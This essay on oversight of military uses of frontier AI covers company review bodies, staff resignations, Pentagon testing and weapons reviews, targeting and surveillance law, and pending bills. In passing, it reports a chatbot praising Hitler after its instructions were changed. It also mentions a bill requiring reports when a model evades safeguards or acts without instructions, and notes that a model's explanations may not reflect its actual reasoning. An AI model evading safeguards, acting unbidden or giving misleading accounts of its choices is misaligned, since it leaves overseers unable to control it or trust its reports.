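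Under a structure dating from October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the company that develops its models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices, and can require changes or halt the release of a model. On paper, this power is stronger than any Turner proposed. But the committee's published role concerns whether a model is safe to release, and OpenAI has not said whether supplying an existing model to a new military customer counts as a release. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined the committee in 2024. He understands this kind of customer better than most directors, but a critic could reasonably prefer a member who had never run an intelligence agency.

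| Body | Who chooses the members? | Formal power over a government contract |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's Review Body (proposed) | The chief scientist | Can delay it for about four weeks and advise against it |
| Microsoft's 2025 review | Microsoft | None of its own; executives acted on the findings |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | None directly; it can replace directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | None stated; it can halt a model's release |

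The White House Accord of September 2026 may lead to more board committees. Its signatories agreed to review their internal safety controls, but those reviews need not cover what their customers do.

### Advice or a veto

Turner made his review body advisory because he thought Google's leaders would not accept anything stronger. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that such compromises fail for three reasons: responsibility spreads across so many people that nobody has to stop a harmful project; unscrupulous competitors take the business; and a well-documented ethics review lets an institution feel it has done its duty when nothing has changed. They propose a binding veto, triggered by conditions set in advance, with appeals and protection against retaliation. Under their proposal, people likely to be harmed by military AI would hold some of the votes.

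They support the argument with a small mathematical model. If *n* people share responsibility and each further person cooperates with probability *α*, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With the default values of six people and 0.95, that share is about 13 per cent. A second formula describes competition between institutions, and under its default values each institution chooses only 15 per cent of full restraint. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 2 per cent, which is the share of harm that a perfectly documented review prevents in the model.

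In Sahoo and colleagues' model, a veto raises enforceable responsibility to 100 per cent only because they chose that value. They also set restraint to whatever level the veto requires. The model is their argument written in symbols, so it is not evidence that a veto would work at a real company.

Their comparison with medical research is more persuasive. An American hospital's ethics board can reject a study on human subjects, and if federal rules cover the research, the hospital's management can't overrule the rejection. These boards usually sit inside the institution they check, as Turner's body would. Their power comes from federal law, so the hospital can't simply take it away. But a developer that gave its own review body a veto could withdraw it when an important contract came along.

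Hassabis came to distrust formal structures altogether. Turner quotes him as saying that he had once wanted to guarantee safety without relying on trust, but later put his energy into "creating real trust" and having a seat at the table. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat when Google negotiated the April agreement, yet the agreement contains no binding concession to employees who raised ethical concerns. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot easily rule that out, which is a good argument for keeping a record of who objected and who overruled them.

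A veto makes the most sense before a contract is signed. Declining a deal then is an ordinary business decision, so the administration's complaint about companies that "seize veto power" over operations does not apply. Google's exit from the drone contest worked this way. After signing, a company that blocks a use may break its contract or invite a supply-chain risk designation. But a veto before signing does little about an "any lawful use" contract unless the reviewers are willing to reject the whole contract as too vague. Turner proposes demanding the government's legal memoranda on the intended uses, but the Pentagon would probably refuse to hand them over.

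### Staff pressure

If neither a board nor a review body can stop a contract, employees can still protest or leave. This worked in 2018, when 4,000 people, nearly 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce of about 85,000, signed the Maven petition. The April 2026 letter against classified work had about 600 signatures, or 0.3 per cent of nearly 195,000 employees. It later reached around a thousand, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google's leaders answered with a memo saying that the company "proudly" works with the US military.

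A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the decline was partly because layoffs have made workers easier to replace and because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Google also fired dozens of people who protested against Nimbus in 2024, according to Engadget. The smaller numbers may therefore reflect fear as much as indifference, and the researcher said many employees had not heard of the deal.

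Turner instead concentrated on one executive whom Google could hardly replace. This came closer to succeeding than one would expect from the numbers. In March, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because Dean and other employees had signed a court brief for Anthropic. But officials who hesitate for this reason can give the contract to a developer with more obedient staff.

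OpenAI amended its terms within days after protests by staff and customers, though the influence of the two groups is difficult to separate. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March 2026, five days after the amendment. She complained that OpenAI had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined" (Landymore, *Top OpenAI Executive Quits in Protest*). A spokesperson answered that the agreement offered "a workable path" for responsible national security uses and kept the company's red lines, according to Michigan Public (2026).

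At Google, the resignations continued into the autumn. Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, had left earlier that month, questioning whether Google could adequately oversee military uses of its technology.

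Liguori also told the BBC that employees feared retaliation and felt the company was watching them. Google denied that staff lacked a safe way to speak up and pointed to its dedicated channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Both accounts could be true, since an employee may distrust a channel the company runs even if nobody has misused it. Turner's proposal would let employees report a suspected violation anonymously to the Review Body's own staff, who would have no role in defence sales and would have to assess the report within ten business days.

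A reporting channel can pass on only what employees know. Liguori and Kirsch objected to the contract's terms and to the company's lack of control, both of which they could learn about from the press. Neither claimed to have seen a specific misuse. The few employees with security clearances might see one, but they could face prosecution for describing it in public, and resigning would end their access to the evidence.

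## Review inside the government customer

Military lawyers, testers and inspectors can examine evidence that a developer's employees may never see. They have security clearances, and their own department holds the prompts, target lists and orders. Most of their checks are older than frontier models, and each begins only when a particular event triggers it.

Two examples can show which of these checks a general-purpose model triggers. The command uses a model to rank 40 vehicles as airstrike targets, and the security office uses one to search the location records of a million phones.

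### Acquisition rules

The Pentagon's main procedure for software is the Software Acquisition Pathway. Before development starts, the office in charge must write plans for testing, cybersecurity, data and support, and a senior official must approve the next phase. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether this procedure suits AI.

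The study works through the planning phase for two hypothetical programmes. The first, called Targeting AI, combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human, and runs on computers near the front with unreliable connections. The second is conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. Comparing the two shows whether any vagueness in the rules is a fault of the pathway as a whole or is specific to AI.

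Lugo and Davis searched the policies in force in November 2025 for instructions that an office could follow on five matters: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over the system's life, and human oversight. They graded the support for each as "Explicit" if a policy gave a direct order, a named role or a clear trigger, "Partial" if a policy was relevant but too general to apply consistently, and "Absent" if they found nothing useful.

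The finding on human oversight corresponds to "Partial". The Pentagon has relevant guidance, including a toolkit on responsible AI, but it is in supplementary documents. The plans an office must write and the approvals it must obtain do not include the AI-specific controls, so each office interprets those controls for itself. One office might require several minutes of human review for each vehicle, while another might only state that an analyst approves the list, and both could probably pass. The pathway was also weak on when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance deteriorates.

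The study applies the wording of policies to an imaginary programme, and the grades are the researchers' own judgements. A careful office may do much more than the documents require. But the pathway's bigger limitation is that many frontier models never go through it. Lugo and Davis note that the Pentagon increasingly obtains generative AI through licences and platform contracts, as with GenAI.mil. If a unit starts ranking vehicles with a chatbot it already has, it has not begun an acquisition programme, so nobody has to write a test plan for the new use.

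A newer instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write code must record which models and versions they used, and a human must approve changes to safety-critical functions. The AI service must also let designated officials audit its use. These are good rules, but they apply to building software, so they would cover a model when it wrote the code for a targeting program but not when it ranked the targets.

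### The budget office and the lost framework

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025, M-25-21 on its use and M-25-22 on its purchase. For "high-impact" uses, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the system, assess its effects, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal.

Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, handle classified information, or are critical to a military mission. Ranking targets clearly falls outside the memoranda. The phone search is harder to place, because protecting bases could count as a critical mission or as ordinary security work, and the department itself would decide which. M-25-21 also exempts the Pentagon from publishing an annual list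 of its AI uses, as other agencies must. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, states that the military keeps its own inventories secret.

President Biden had partly filled this gap in October 2024 with NSM-25, a memorandum on AI and national security, and an accompanying framework. The framework banned certain uses. It also required agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact uses and to have the systems involved evaluated by people who had not developed them.

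In June 2026, President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The White House gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a new policy for national security systems. The policy should match the civilian rules in M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which gives them wide discretion. No replacement appears to be public, and part of the guidance will stay secret because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

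Commentators disagree about whether NSPM-11 made policy more or less cautious. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise sees a shift from governance to fast adoption. The Arms Control Association, however, sees a "more cautious, custodial stance". NSPM-11 is more cautious than Trump's orders of early 2025 but looser than the framework it replaced. The comparison with that framework matters more for internal review, because agencies have lost a written list of banned uses.

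### Operational testing

In an operational test, soldiers try a system in realistic conditions before the Defense Department relies on it. Congress created an office for operational testing in 1983, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary.

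The law requires operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production, and the director can choose to oversee other programmes. A chatbot licence would not normally qualify. The Maven Smart System might, because it has become a long-term programme with its own funding. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029. Even if Maven were tested while running Claude, the results would show little about how it performs with Grok.

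In May 2025, Hegseth cut the testing office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential work that no statute required and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

Heidy Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself". The Pentagon made four frontier AI awards two months after the cut. Khlaaf argued that testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to arrange these awards, and that the commercial models would probably not meet the normal standard for critical military work. She also cited Grok's praise of Hitler after xAI changed the model's standing instructions, which a supplier can do without retraining the model.

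Khlaaf accepted that research and experiments may not need full testing. The July 2025 awards were formally for prototypes, which was a reasonable defence for less than full testing until the military used frontier models in Venezuela and Iran.

Hegseth was also right that the testing office is not the only tester. Each service has its own testers, but they answer to the service that wants the system. A similar problem may arise with Project Agincourt, his September 2026 plan for an autonomous warfare command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that one task force will be responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, so the people who declare a system ready will belong to the organisation waiting to use it.

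NSPM-11 calls for more rigorous tests. It gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, with the NSA's director in charge of the Pentagon's part. Good methods would help, but the office has been halved and has fewer people to apply them.

### Weapons reviews

A weapons review, usually called an Article 36 review, is a state's legal check of a new weapon before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires the department's lawyers to review any weapon it intends to acquire.

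The lawyers ask, for example, whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target. A missile needs such a review, but a model that ranks vehicles for the missile probably does not, because the model itself injures nobody and the lawyers approved the missile years ago. Article 36 gives lawyers in other countries a better argument for a review, since a command that approves targets at machine speed may have adopted a new "method of warfare". States disagree about what that phrase covers.

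Even a thorough review would cover only the weapon's intended use, but the decision to strike a particular vehicle also depends on who is inside and who is nearby. Military lawyers advise on those questions separately, before or during the operation. If an analyst has 15 seconds to assess each vehicle, the lawyer also has at most 15 seconds to advise on it.

Hegseth is trying to speed up weapons reviews, at least for weapons against drones. A memorandum of 28 September 2026 sets a target of 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth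 issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reported that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, which may have altered some details. Ten days may be enough to review a net gun, but it would be very little time for software that behaves differently with each new version. If the Pentagon extended the approach to AI, a program that only analyses data could easily be treated like the sensor and avoid extensive review.

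### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the rule most often cited in arguments about military AI. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

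Such a weapon must pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before the armed forces receive it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries take part in both. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that early research needs no review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023), though Congress now requires notice of waivers.

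The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found no use of that phrase in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision.

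The command with 40 vehicles would not need a senior review. Its analyst chooses the targets, so the weapon that strikes them is at most semi-autonomous, and the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the reviews. The directive sets no minimum time for the analyst's decision. If the command kept the same ranking model but removed the analyst and let the software send the ten highest-ranked vehicles as targets straight to a group of armed drones, the combined system could select and engage targets by itself. It would then need the reviews unless an exception applied.

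CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses what to strike should now count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. A House bill would partly do this by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The current boundary made sense when a person had to find the targets, but it makes much less sense when a model does most of that work and the person has a few seconds to disagree.

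Cyber weapons are also exempt from senior review, so a model could choose and attack a network by itself without that review. The exemption has become more important now that frontier models can attack computer networks.

Outsiders can't tell how often the reviews take place. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon gave a clear answer about its use of the process in 2019, but told campaigners in 2023 that it could not comment on specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving important terms ambiguous.

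The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still seems to be current. NSPM-11 required an update by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. People still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was when Tan (2026) wrote about the directive in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unreleased April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates the action. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational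 decisions. That may well describe current practice, but it goes further than Directive 3000.09 requires, so a commander could take the human out of the loop for such a decision without necessarily violating the directive.

### Privacy officers and the surveillance court

The weapons rules don't apply to the search of a million phones. The Pentagon, the main intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security each have a privacy and civil-liberties officer who advises the agency's head, handles complaints and reports to Congress. The officer could review the phone search at any time but can't forbid it.

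Agencies must also assess the privacy effects of ordinary computer systems that collect identifiable information about the public. The statute that requires this exempts national security systems, and the security office could argue that its records contain no names. Some internal offices have also become weaker. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed nearly all the staff of its civil rights and civil liberties office, which had handled complaints about border and immigration agencies.

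People often assume that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose federal judges hear the government's requests in secret, would have to approve a search like this. To wiretap a person in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must normally show the court probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a judge approving each target. Usually once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme's general rules for how agencies choose targets, how long they keep the messages and how they may search them. Those rules apply whether an analyst or a model runs the search. The court does not test the model, and it learns of most violations from the government.

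Commercially bought data can fall outside this system because the act mainly covers interception, surveillance devices and orders that compel a company to hand over information, while a broker sells its records voluntarily. Another federal law stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving many customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover a broker that bought the data from a weather app. The security office therefore does not have to apply for permission to search the data, and no judge learns of the search. Toh and Ayoub would require a warrant for much of this data.

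In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told the office of Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant. Its staff could search the American records only with approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and senior leaders, who had given permission five times in two and a half years. These rules did restrain the agency, but it wrote them and can relax them. It has a reason to relax them if a model can search the location records of a million phones in an afternoon.

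The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was supposed to provide a more independent view. It is a federal agency with five seats and access to classified information, and its job is to check whether counterterrorism programmes respect civil liberties. It has published detailed reports on Section 702. In January 2025, Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. At the end of 2025 the board still had one member, and it needed three to open a new investigation.

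### Inspectors general

An inspector general can investigate any of these uses, whatever the software, in response to a complaint or a request from Congress, or on their own initiative. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, interview staff and read classified records, so an investigator could find out what the analyst saw on the screen and how long the approval took. In 2022 the office published an evaluation of Project Maven, but it covered contract management, not the choice of targets.

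Inspectors general can report and recommend, usually long after the event, but they can't order a unit to stop. The law also lets the defense secretary prohibit an inquiry that involves operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters, if he decides that national security requires it. Almost any inquiry into target selection would involve such matters. If he prohibits an inquiry, Congress must be notified and given his reasons.

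Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law, which requires advance notice and reasons, but did not reinstate them. In September 2025, Hegseth told senior officers that he was overhauling the complaints process and wanted no more anonymous complaints. Some complaints are frivolous, and a long inquiry can damage an innocent officer's career. But an analyst who sees misuse on a classified network has few other places to report it, and may not dare to give a name.

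| Check | What triggers it | Ranking 40 vehicles | Searching a million phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software pathway | A formal software programme | Only if the tool is part of one | Only if the tool is part of one |
| Operational testing | A major programme, or one the director selects | Possible for Maven, unlikely for a chatbot | Unlikely |
| Weapons review | Acquisition of a weapon | Probably not | No |
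| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself | Not while an analyst chooses | No |
| Privacy officer | Privacy concerns or a complaint | Rarely | Yes, but only to advise |
| Surveillance court | Surveillance under the foreign intelligence act | No | No, if the data was bought |
| Inspector general | A complaint, a request or the inspector's own decision | Yes, usually afterwards | Yes, usually afterwards |

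### The United Kingdom's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence has an AI policy, JSP 936, that applies across defence and not only to weapons. It dates from November 2024 and includes software that only advises. Each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. A tool that ranked 40 vehicles would therefore need an assessment. The riskiest proposals go to senior officials or ministers. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires it to review weapons.

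British intelligence services face a stricter rule on bulk data than their American counterparts. They generally need a warrant approved by an independent judicial commissioner to keep a large set of personal records that mostly concern people of no intelligence interest. This applies even if they bought the records. The rule doesn't cover the armed forces as a whole, so a British military security office might not be bound by it. The ministry's reviewers are its own employees. An ethics panel with outside members can advise them but doesn't approve projects.

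### What insiders can do and whom they answer to

An internal reviewer can prevent a harmful use more directly than anybody else. A lawyer at the command knows the rules of engagement, can read the intelligence on each vehicle and can warn the commander in time to call off the strike. Nobody at a developer could do this, and an outside auditor would arrive months later. Commanders also have their own reasons to want reliable systems. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that humans need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it", the Associated Press reported.

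Even reviewers inside the government don't see everything. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to examine commercial systems, because the companies own so much of it. A military lawyer who knows all about a target may still know very little about why the model ranked it first.

Reviewers inside the department can be independent of the unit that uses a model, and some are independent of the service that bought it. Few are protected from the secretary or the president. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks to the president's orders. Their successors can still object to a use of AI, but they know they may be removed for it.

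Congress ordered another internal body, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defence law for 2026. ARI, an advocacy group, says the committee will study advanced AI and how the military should adopt it. Its members are senior Pentagon officials, who would be reviewing a policy of rapid adoption that their own secretary ordered. According to LawAI, the committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and it only has to meet once every three months and report by 31 January 2027.

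A check is harder to remove if a statute requires it. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive much of the software pathway, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews under Directive 3000.09, but neither can abolish the testing office or the inspector general. Hegseth halved the testing office's staff but left its legal duties in place.

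## Congress, the courts and the press as checks

Congress created the Pentagon's testing office and its inspector general, and it can give both new duties or more money. It can also forbid a use of AI across the government, which no developer or military lawyer can do. By early December 2026, it had not set general limits on how the armed forces use frontier models, though members of both parties had proposed some.

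### What Congress can do

A statute is the strongest tool, because it binds every agency and supplier until Congress changes it. But both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A president has little reason to sign a law that restricts his administration's use of AI, so members often attach such limits to a bill he needs.

Congress also decides what agencies may spend. In 2003 it cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching records of people's travel, purchases and communications. The security office's search of a million phones applies the same idea on a smaller scale. The funding cut was only partly effective because a classified annex let some of the programme's tools continue elsewhere.

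Congress has less control over money it has provided outside the annual budget. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that a 2025 law gave the Pentagon $152.4 billion in this way, of which the department had committed $148.5 billion by the end of September 2026. A temporary funding law barred most new programmes until 11 December, but the known frontier model agreements predate it, so they could probably continue.

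Committees can demand reports and pressure officials who don't deliver them. The Senate's 2027 defence bill, for example, limits some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

Members of Congress can learn about secret uses of AI in classified briefings, but they can do little with what they hear. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, which is why Senator Mike Gravel could read part of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record in 1971. But the Senate can still punish a senator who reveals secrets this way, and the executive branch may stop sharing secrets with that senator.

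The Pentagon's leaders also control who speaks to Congress. In October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required formal approval for nearly all the department's contacts with Congress, including by the commanders who run operations. CBS News' *Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress* notes an exception for the inspector general. An officer who thinks a targeting tool is unreliable therefore needs approval to raise the problem officially with committee staff, though federal law still lets service members write to Congress on their own behalf.

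The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, usually because a committee asks or a statute requires it, and publishes most of its reports. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue for them, but it cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It could therefore examine how the Pentagon manages Maven much more easily than how an intelligence agency uses a model. Agencies can also ignore GAO's recommendations.

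A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony, normally with the support of its chair or a majority of its members. Members of the minority party can write letters, but the recipients have no legal duty to answer. In September 2025, for example, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat in the minority, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the Pentagon's award to xAI after the company's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler.

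### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so that act is the most likely place for rules on military AI. The House passed its version of the 2027 act, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its version, S. 4784, in June. A motion to move towards debate in the full Senate then got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, and the Senate has not returned to the bill, according to Greenberg Traurig.

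Congress still had no final text at the start of December. Lau and colleagues report that committee staff were negotiating a compromise while other members tried to add limits on chip exports. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

The Senate committee's provisions on AI and autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

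| Subject of the Senate clause | What the Pentagon would have to do | What it would probably need from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep commanders ultimately responsible for force | Software that leaves the decision to a person |
| Supervision | Let operators intervene, end a task and take manual control | A stop function that works without the developer |
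| Records | Give operators monitoring data and keep the data and logic behind target selection | Detailed logs of each recommendation |
| Review and testing | Follow the senior review process as a legal duty and test systems against adaptive adversaries | Access for testers, including to new versions |
| Incidents | Record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place | Help in explaining faults |
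| Nuclear weapons | Keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate one | Probably nothing |

Much of this is already Pentagon policy under Directive 3000.09. Putting it in a statute would still matter, because Hegseth can rewrite the directive without Congress. The clause on records would also help anyone investigating a strike. A log of the language model's version, its inputs and the analyst's actions would be better evidence than the model's written explanation of a choice, which may not match what produced that choice.

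The testing clause would give more work to an office that Hegseth halved in 2025. The administration's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The Senate clauses might change nothing for the command that ranks 40 vehicles. If the final definitions cover only weapons that choose their own targets, they would not cover the command's tool, because an analyst approves each strike. The House proposal to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning would affect frontier models more directly, since they mostly sort, rank and plan.

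The advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds of human attention before an AI weapon strikes, Axios reports. The command's analyst, who has 15 seconds per vehicle, would meet that requirement. The rule would prevent the most automatic approvals, but commanders could then treat five seconds as enough, which is too short for anyone to check who is inside a vehicle.

The nuclear clause is also narrow. It would keep AI out of the decision to launch but would not stop a model from selecting nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the decision personally but choose from options that a model had prepared. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a ban on AI selection of nuclear targets in a separate bill.

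### Other bills on AI

The Senate committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several bills from individual Democrats. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require records for review after a strike, a new review when an AI system changes significantly, and anonymous channels for staff to report misuse. Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions", and Senator Elissa Slotkin's would bar autonomous systems from killing without human authorisation.

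Schiff's bill would also forbid the Pentagon to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities, or to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. The office searching location data from a million phones could probably work around both rules. It would say it flagged people for unusual movements near military bases, and the government already maintains that it can legally buy location data. To stop the search, Congress would have to require a warrant for purchased data or expressly ban such searches.

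The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, would apply to suppliers that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reports that these companies would have to tell the department who has access to their models' weights, and when a model has evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours and serious flaws within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

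Under this bill, the Pentagon would learn much more about its suppliers, including faults that a voluntary outside test might miss. But this information would go from the developer to the Pentagon, and neither Congress nor anyone else would learn from it what the Pentagon does with the model.

Two broader bills also focus on developers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

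An earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte addressed government use only by asking GAO to evaluate how agencies were adopting AI. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, GAO would measure progress and identify rules that affect innovation or burden infrastructure. Such a review would probably find little misuse by agencies.

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of a SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks of developers' work, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions no duties for government customers. A soldier might benefit from a safer model, as under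 the state laws, but the announced provisions would not reveal how the soldier's unit used it.

### Notice within 72 hours

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring the government to notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive cyber systems. The rule would apply to each system that can start an operation without human approval and could affect civilian infrastructure.

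The notice would confirm that the government had identified the responsible unit and commander and assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable damage. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the officials who did the review, and publish a redacted summary.

Malik and colleagues rely on this questioning to expose empty paperwork. They argue that officials can easily falsify a form but would struggle to keep up a false story through repeated interviews. They know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight. They also acknowledge research suggesting that legislators avoid such laborious work and prefer to wait until somebody raises an alarm.

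American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of certain missions to kill or capture people. Malik and colleagues contrast this with military cyber operations, which they say need only a quarterly briefing. They overlook 10 U.S.C. § 395, which requires written notice within 48 hours of "sensitive" military cyber operations. But that deadline runs from the operation itself. The deadline they propose would run from the authorisation, and this earlier notice would be useful because an autonomous system might operate for months under a single authorisation.

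Military planners would object that a notice could leak while the operation was under way. Malik and colleagues answer that it would contain conclusions without the classified evidence behind them. This is not quite convincing, because an adversary would still want to know the scope of the targets. A better answer is that Congress already receives secrets of this kind. The president can at first limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, and the same limit could apply here. Eight people are less likely to leak than two full committees, but they have less time and expert help to check what they are told.

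Other democracies would have to change their laws first. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and found that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations run under intelligence rather than military authority. Australia's committee may not review particular operations. Britain's can do so only if the prime minister agrees that the operation is over, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. The researchers did the grading themselves. Three runs of a language model also identified one eligible body, but exactly matched only 53 per cent of the researchers' individual grades.

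Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's approach, under which a minister can postpone a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and allow the review afterwards. Combined with a notice at the start, this would protect a running operation and give somebody outside the executive a record of it. It is a reasonable compromise, though the committee could not prevent harm in the meantime.

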